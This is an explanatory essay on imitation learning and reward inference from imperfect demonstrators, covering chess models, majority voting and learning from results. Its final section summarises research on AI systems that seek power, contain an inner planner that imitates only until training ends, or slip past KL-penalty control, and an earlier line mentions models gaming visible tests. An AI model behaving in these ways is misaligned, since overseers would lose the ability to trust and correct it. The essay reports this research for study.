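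A learner using the noisy choice model might compare two hypotheses: that the cook values salt 1 more than sugar, or values sugar 1 more than salt. With β at 1, each choice of salt is about 2.7 times (0.73/0.27) as likely under the first hypothesis, and the one choice of sugar favors the second by the same ratio. If the hypotheses started out equally likely, nine choices of salt and one of sugar make the odds about 3,000 to 1 that the cook prefers salt. A system acting on this conclusion would always use salt.

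The same calculation goes wrong when mistakes are systematic. Suppose a woman wants to be in bed by 11, but on eight nights out of ten she gives in and watches another episode. The learner calculates odds of about 400 to 1 that she prefers the episode to sleep, and a system trying to help her might start the next one automatically. More data would only make the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion, because its model treats all mistakes as random and so counts anything she does consistently as something she wants.

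Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman in which repeated mistakes of the same kind led to wrong inferences about what the demonstrator was trying to do.

An error in β does little harm. Halving β and doubling every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a learner with the wrong β misjudges the size of the rewards but not their order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) confirms that the noisy choice model tolerates any error in β. But it also proves that under many models, even the smallest error about how much the demonstrator discounts future rewards, or about how her actions affect the world, removes any guarantee that the inferred reward function will be close to the true one.

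Allowing for noise is still better than assuming a perfect demonstrator. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the noisy choice model tolerates many more kinds of error than a model that assumes perfection. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that none of the three standard models is robust to small departures from the behaviour it predicts. These results concern guarantees and do not show that the inference usually fails in practice.

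### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the goal

An obvious remedy is to infer the demonstrator's biases along with her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann show that no amount of behaviour is enough to do this. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including all of her biases. If *R* is her reward function, *p* her planner and π her behaviour, then:

*p*(*R*) = π

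The learner sees only π. Suppose it even knows what she would do in every possible situation. Any reward function at all still fits, as long as the learner pairs it with a suitable planner. Here are four explanations of the woman who stays up late:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Sleep, more than another episode | Sensibly, except when temptation is close |
| Doing exactly what she does | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
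| Not doing what she does | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing | Would act this way whatever she valued |

*The last three rows apply general constructions from Armstrong and Mindermann.*

All four predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer would not show which is right. Only the first seems reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual preference for the simplest theory that fits the data would favour the other three.

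The complexity of an explanation here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can calculate the behaviour from a planner and a reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The three strange explanations come close to this minimum, because each adds only a line or two to that description.

A reasonable explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each bias is. For example, an irrelevant number that people have just seen may affect how much they will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of human biases would contain a vast number of such details.

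Suppose the behaviour takes a million bits to describe, a strange explanation adds 100 bits, and the reasonable one adds 10,000. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit. The reasonable explanation would then start out 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times less likely than the strange one. No observation could change this ratio, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

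Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not even let us tell whether they want something or want to avoid it. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the reasonable explanation and change the planner so that it reverses them back, the new explanation fits just as well and is hardly any longer.

A system that could not rule out any reward function would have no safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that every policy would, under some reward function, incur at least half the largest possible loss.

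One step in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, that every reasonable explanation is long, is a conjecture. They infer it from how complicated human biases are, how much people disagree about what is rational, and how many attempts to find a simple theory have failed. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is very short, but they would already need to know which explanation was reasonable. The argument about reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture.

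People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation alone. If Meltzoff was right about the toddlers, they were already relying on such an assumption, because nothing in the adult's movements ruled out that he wanted his hand to slip.

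### Ways to supply the missing assumptions

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman assumed that the demonstrator had particular known biases, and estimated the strength of these biases together with her preferences. One of them was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *r* that arrives after a delay *D* feels worth:

*r* / (1 + *kD*)

The parameter *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, watching an episode is worth 4 immediately, and feeling rested is worth 7 but comes a day later. At bedtime, feeling rested seems worth only 3.5, so the woman watches the episode. A day earlier, the episode seems worth only 2 and feeling rested 2.3, so she might set the television to switch off at 11. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting can explain both actions and conclude that she values sleep more than the episode. The method depends on assuming the right biases, and the proof about discounting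 suggests that a nearly correct formula may not be good enough.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to attention. A driver who passes very close to a cyclist may not care about cyclists, or may not have noticed this one. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can easily confuse the two. The paper's method estimates which objects a driver tends to overlook. Its large-scale test used AI agents in recorded traffic scenarios, so the method may work less well on people.

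In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's biases instead of assuming them. One version of their method uses tasks whose goals the researchers know, such as a maze with stated prizes. The system learns how the demonstrator's choices differ from the best ones, and uses this to interpret what she does when her goal is unknown. This assumes she has the same biases in both kinds of task. Another version assumes she is close to noisily rational, so it starts with a model of a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit her behaviour.

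In experiments with simulated demonstrators, learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but it required an approximate planner whose own errors outweighed the benefit. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also takes the learning approach, treating reward inference as a supervised learning problem.

Daniel Brown and colleagues proposed in 2019 that people rank demonstrations from worse to better. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards that the system assigns to two demonstrations, it models the probability that a person ranks the second above the first as:

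exp(*R*₂) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

This applies the noisy choice model to whole demonstrations instead of single actions, with β set to 1. Training adjusts the reward function until demonstrations that people ranked higher receive higher total reward. If the woman ranks her two early nights above her eight late ones, the same ten nights now indicate that she values sleep.

Ranking helps when people judge behaviour better than they produce it, as they often do. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because ranking is also behaviour. A person who consistently ranked her nights in reverse order by mistake would produce the same data as someone with the opposite preferences who ranked correctly.

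Developers of language models typically use the same formula to train the reward models that predict which answers people prefer. If most people are biased towards answers that sound confident, the reward model will learn to reward confidence, whether or not the answers are right.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) approaches this problem by changing β, which sets how rational the noisy choice model assumes people to be. In the cook example, each choice multiplied the odds by 2.7 with β at 1, but would multiply them by only 1.1 with β at 0.1. A developer could therefore use a lower β for comparisons in which people are likely to be biased. But the developer would first have to know which comparisons to distrust, and ten of them that favoured the same kind of answer would still count as much as one ordinary comparison.

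## How a learner can do better than its demonstrators

A learner can sometimes outperform its demonstrators without working out what they were trying to do. If it has many demonstrators, it can do what most of them do and so avoid mistakes that only a few make. If it can see the results of its own attempts, it can repeat what works, even if nobody has demonstrated it.

### Averaging and temperature

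A perfect predictor of text gives each answer the probability with which writers give it, but a developer does not have to use those probabilities unchanged. Most language models have a setting called temperature, *T*, which adjusts the probabilities before the model picks a token. If *pᵢ* is the original probability of answer *i*, the new one is:

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*)

The sum covers every possible answer *j*. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most probable answer even more probable. Near zero, the model almost always gives that answer, which is much like taking a majority vote among the demonstrators.

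Suppose 60% of demonstrators choose correctly and the rest all make the same mistake. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares both probabilities, so the model is right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. At 0.1, it is right 98% of the time. If only 40% of demonstrators are correct, the same settings make the model worse than they are:

| Demonstrators | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.1 |
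|---|---|---|---|
| 60% correct, 40% make one particular error | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 40% correct, 60% make one particular error | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 40% correct, 60% split evenly among six errors | 40% | 73% | over 99.9% |

*Probability that the model answers correctly.*

The last two rows have the same share of correct demonstrators, but lowering the temperature helps only when the errors are scattered, because then the correct answer is still the most common one.

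### Chess models that beat their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that a model "transcends" when it outperforms every expert who produced its training data. They prove that this can't happen when the model samples at a temperature of 1 and each expert is equally likely to have supplied any given example, because a perfect imitator then scores the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

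"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" tested lower temperatures on chess. Its models had 50 million parameters and were trained to continue records of human games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players rated up to a certain limit. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

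Most of the improvement came from a few positions. In games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This makes sense if weak players usually choose reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, with different players blundering in different positions.

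Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. The stronger players may share more of their weaknesses, so a vote among them would remove fewer errors. Consistent with this explanation, players in the 1500 dataset chose less varied moves in the same positions. But the comparison covers only three datasets, which also differed in skill, so it can't show that variety caused the difference in results.

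The researchers also stress that removing errors is different from finding new solutions. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose common moves more often and rare moves less often, even when the rare move is brilliant.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when models share errors. On a set of legal questions, a majority vote among 15 language models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 people guessing at random would do about as well on questions with four options. Comparing the vote with the best model slightly favors the best model, because identifying it requires an answer key. Still,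 the results show that agreement among many models may be weak evidence that they are right.

### Demonstrators who know different things

A model can overcome some shared errors if the people who know a subject write about it more than the people who don't. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "skill selection".

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the text perfectly will be right this often:

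0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The model beats both experts without changing the temperature. This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, because the proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have supplied any example. If the lawyer and the doctor wrote equally about both fields, the model would score only 60%. If each wrote mostly about the other's field, the model would do worse than either of them.

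Abreu and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text about fictional people and places, generated by simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts. When the experts' errors were independent and each expert knew 20% of the facts, a model trained on text from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. When each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about the facts it knew, a model trained on text from enough experts was almost perfectly accurate.

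A harder task is to answer questions that no single demonstrator could. One person may know where a singer was born, and another may know who the mayor of that town is, but neither can name the mayor of the singer's birthplace. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, while a simple method based on which names occur together answered 20% correctly. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right.

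A learner that combines facts can therefore give correct answers that no demonstrator knew, which a vote alone cannot do. But every fact it combines was already in the training text. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### Learning from results

In the earlier pretraining example, 30% of writers gave a wrong answer, so the best predictor gave that answer a probability *q* of 0.3. Suppose a program instead checks each of the model's own answers and awards 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The model's average score is then 1 − *q*, which is highest when *q* is zero, regardless of how many people make the mistake.

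In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games. It began with random moves, played against itself and learned from who won. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That older version had started by imitating human players.

The researchers also trained a similar network on human expert games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training.

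Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise millions of times and find out each time whether it won. Most tasks don't allow as much practice or give such clear feedback. A learner must also succeed occasionally before it has anything to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of containing a success. If imitation has raised its success rate to one in ten, a batch of the same size will almost certainly contain one. This is a good reason to start with demonstrations, even flawed ones.

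Learning from results, like the critical learning described earlier, removes wrong answers more readily than useless steps. Training will tend to stop a robot from tapping a box before opening it only if the tap uses time or energy and this lowers the reward. The reward must also measure what the developer wants. Otherwise, a model may learn, for example, to write programs that pass a visible test but fail elsewhere.

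Developers can combine imperfect demonstrations with rewards. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a method for learning from observations of an expert, who may be far from optimal, with the aim of surpassing that expert. These observations are easier to collect because nobody has to verify that the expert's behaviour is optimal.

### An agent that learned to follow an expert

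DeepMind's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* shows how copying and learning from results can work together. Its agent explored a simulated landscape, where it had to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order that it did not know. It gained a point for each correct sphere and lost one for each wrong sphere. With five spheres, a random guess at the order had a 1 in 12 chance of being right. During training, a scripted expert that knew the order was sometimes present. Copying the expert did not itself earn the agent any points.

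Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, a later account of the same work, measured how much the agent relied on the expert:

½ × (*F* − *S*)/*E* + ½ × (*H* − *S*)/*E*

Here *E* is the expert's score, and the agent's score is *F* when the expert stays throughout, *H* when the expert leaves halfway, and *S* when the expert is never present. An agent that can only follow scores as much as the expert while the expert is there and nothing afterwards, so the measure is ½ + ¼, or 0.75. For an agent that also remembers the route after the expert leaves, the measure is 1. For an agent that does equally well without an expert, it is 0.

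In a simple version with four spheres on a small, flat field, the agent passed through all of these stages. It first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route. Later the measure fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to try different orders, find the correct one and complete it faster than the expert. The expert always went through the centre of each sphere, although touching the edge was enough. The agent could improve on this inefficient method because it lost points for wasted time.

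Without an expert, the same kind of agent scored nothing and learned to avoid the spheres. It needed the expert to discover that visiting them could earn rewards, and it could go beyond what the expert did only by learning from those rewards.

The researchers' most capable agent never became independent in this way. They made its tasks harder as it improved, so following the expert remained worthwhile. The same agent went in the expert's direction in all 1,000 trials of the two-action test. After the expert left, it could continue along the demonstrated route for several periods of 900 steps, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps.

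The agent could also infer and remember the correct route when up to 30% of the expert's movement was random noise. But when the expert visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed, and it repeated the wrong route after the expert had left. It did this even though it lost points for wrong spheres along the way, which gave it some evidence that the route was bad.

The researchers attribute this failure to training the agent with only near-perfect experts. Copying had always worked, so the agent had no reason to learn when to stop. They suggest training agents with unreliable experts too, including some with different goals. The wrong-route result shows that an agent can learn entirely from rewards and still copy a bad demonstrator, if copying never reduced its reward during training. The result comes from individual episodes, so it doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

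### Imitation and innovation

Yiu and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models, which they called "imitation engines", pass on existing knowledge but do not innovate. In their view, innovation requires a learner to seek new information about the world and revise beliefs that prove wrong, while predicting text only requires it to reproduce what people have already written.

The study tested this with questions about everyday objects. Suppose you need to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and you can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid is the object most closely associated with coffee, but the pot would protect your hand. In another part of the study, participants chose which object went best with the usual tool, the sleeve, and the lid was the right answer.

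| Participants | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged three to seven | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| 30 adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |

*Results from Yiu and colleagues.*

Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, did almost as well as people at choosing objects that go together. They did much worse at solving the problems, where they tended to choose the coffee lid again.

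The researchers also used a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Four-year-olds experimented with the blocks and worked out which ones made it light up. Language models struggled to draw the right conclusions from written descriptions of the children's experiments. Some cited the researchers' own earlier papers, which shows how hard it is to give a model a problem it has never read about.

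These results described models available in 2023, and the general claim no longer holds. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that as you place more points on a flat surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model can't have copied the disproof from its training text, because nobody had found one in 80 years.

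This does not settle whether imitation alone can produce innovation, because newer models learn in other ways too. Since it introduced o1 in 2024, OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In mathematics, a program can often check the answers. The model that disproved the conjecture very probably had this kind of training.

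Some of the models that Yiu and colleagues tested had also been through reinforcement learning, but it was based on which answers people preferred. The researchers point out that human feedback may only remove the most obvious errors. A model that learns which answers people like has much less opportunity to discover something people don't know.

Learning from results may have made the difference, but the newer models are also larger and were trained on more text. A fair test would give the same open problems to two versions of one model, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without. Some of the ability may also come from combining things that different people wrote, as in the experiment with fictional facts. The narrower claim that pure imitation is not enough for major discoveries is therefore plausible but unproven.

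### Does imitation limit what a system will do?

Imitation may make a system safer if it keeps the system close to human behaviour. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they did. A system that took control and allowed extinction would be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

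Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, describes how imitation might go wrong. People often make decisions by planning, so a system that imitates them well will probably learn some kind of planning, but it may not learn exactly the right kind. For example, a shopkeeper might plan only a few months ahead and stop pursuing more profit once the business provides a comfortable living. A system trained on her decisions might learn to plan for profit without learning those limits. It might then seek money and power indefinitely, because these help increase profit.

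Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was. Small mistakes in imitation might be harmless, and developers might be able to restrict a model to designs that cannot plan this way.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data would be evidence against the dangerous version. If the shopkeeper had been planning without limits, she would have behaved very differently, and a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to notice this. The system might instead learn that people behave normally in most situations but plan without limits in a few special ones. That explanation would be more complicated, and nothing in training would favour it.

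This is a strong reply if the system has finished learning and fits its data well. It is less reassuring for a system partway through training, which might learn to plan before it learns how limited human planning is. There is also little data on what people would do with far more power than anyone has had. An accurate imitation of a person who suddenly gained such power might not be safe, although an imitator may never acquire it.

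Another worry is that a planning process inside the imitator could have its own goal and imitate people only until training ends. Cohen and Hutter argue that such a process would not make predictions more accurate. During training it would only let the part that imitates people run, and training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They admit that the argument is not conclusive and depends partly on how the network is built.

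Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe an imitator with a mathematical guarantee in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, so the probabilities add up to less than 1, and it asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. If it gave two possible actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, it would ask for help 20% of the time. They prove a limit on how likely an event can be with the imitator in charge if it would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. The imitator also needs help less and less often. This is a theoretical design, and ordinary language models do not ask a demonstrator what to do when they are unsure.

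The argument for safety applies only to systems that imitate. Lowering a model's temperature makes it imitate less exactly, but mainly shifts it towards things people commonly do. Reinforcement learning can lead it to actions no person would take. Cohen and Hutter themselves consider advanced systems that plan over the long term for reward much more dangerous than imitators, and want regulators to treat them differently.

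Developers often try to keep some of the protection by penalising a model for moving too far from the original predictor. If π(*a*) is the probability that the trained model takes action *a*, and *b*(*a*) is the predictor's probability for the same action, the penalty is proportional to:

Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/*b*(*a*))

This penalty grows slowly as actions become less likely. If the model always takes an action that the predictor gave a 1% probability, the sum is 4.6. For an action with a probability of one in a million, it is 13.8, only three times as much. A large enough reward could outweigh either penalty.

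Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty may not reliably control an advanced system if the predictor is a Bayesian model of a trusted demonstrator. They acknowledge that the systems of the time were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but their experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the problem could arise in practice. As a theoretical alternative, they propose that the system avoid anything the demonstrator might not do, which is stricter than avoiding only what she would not do.
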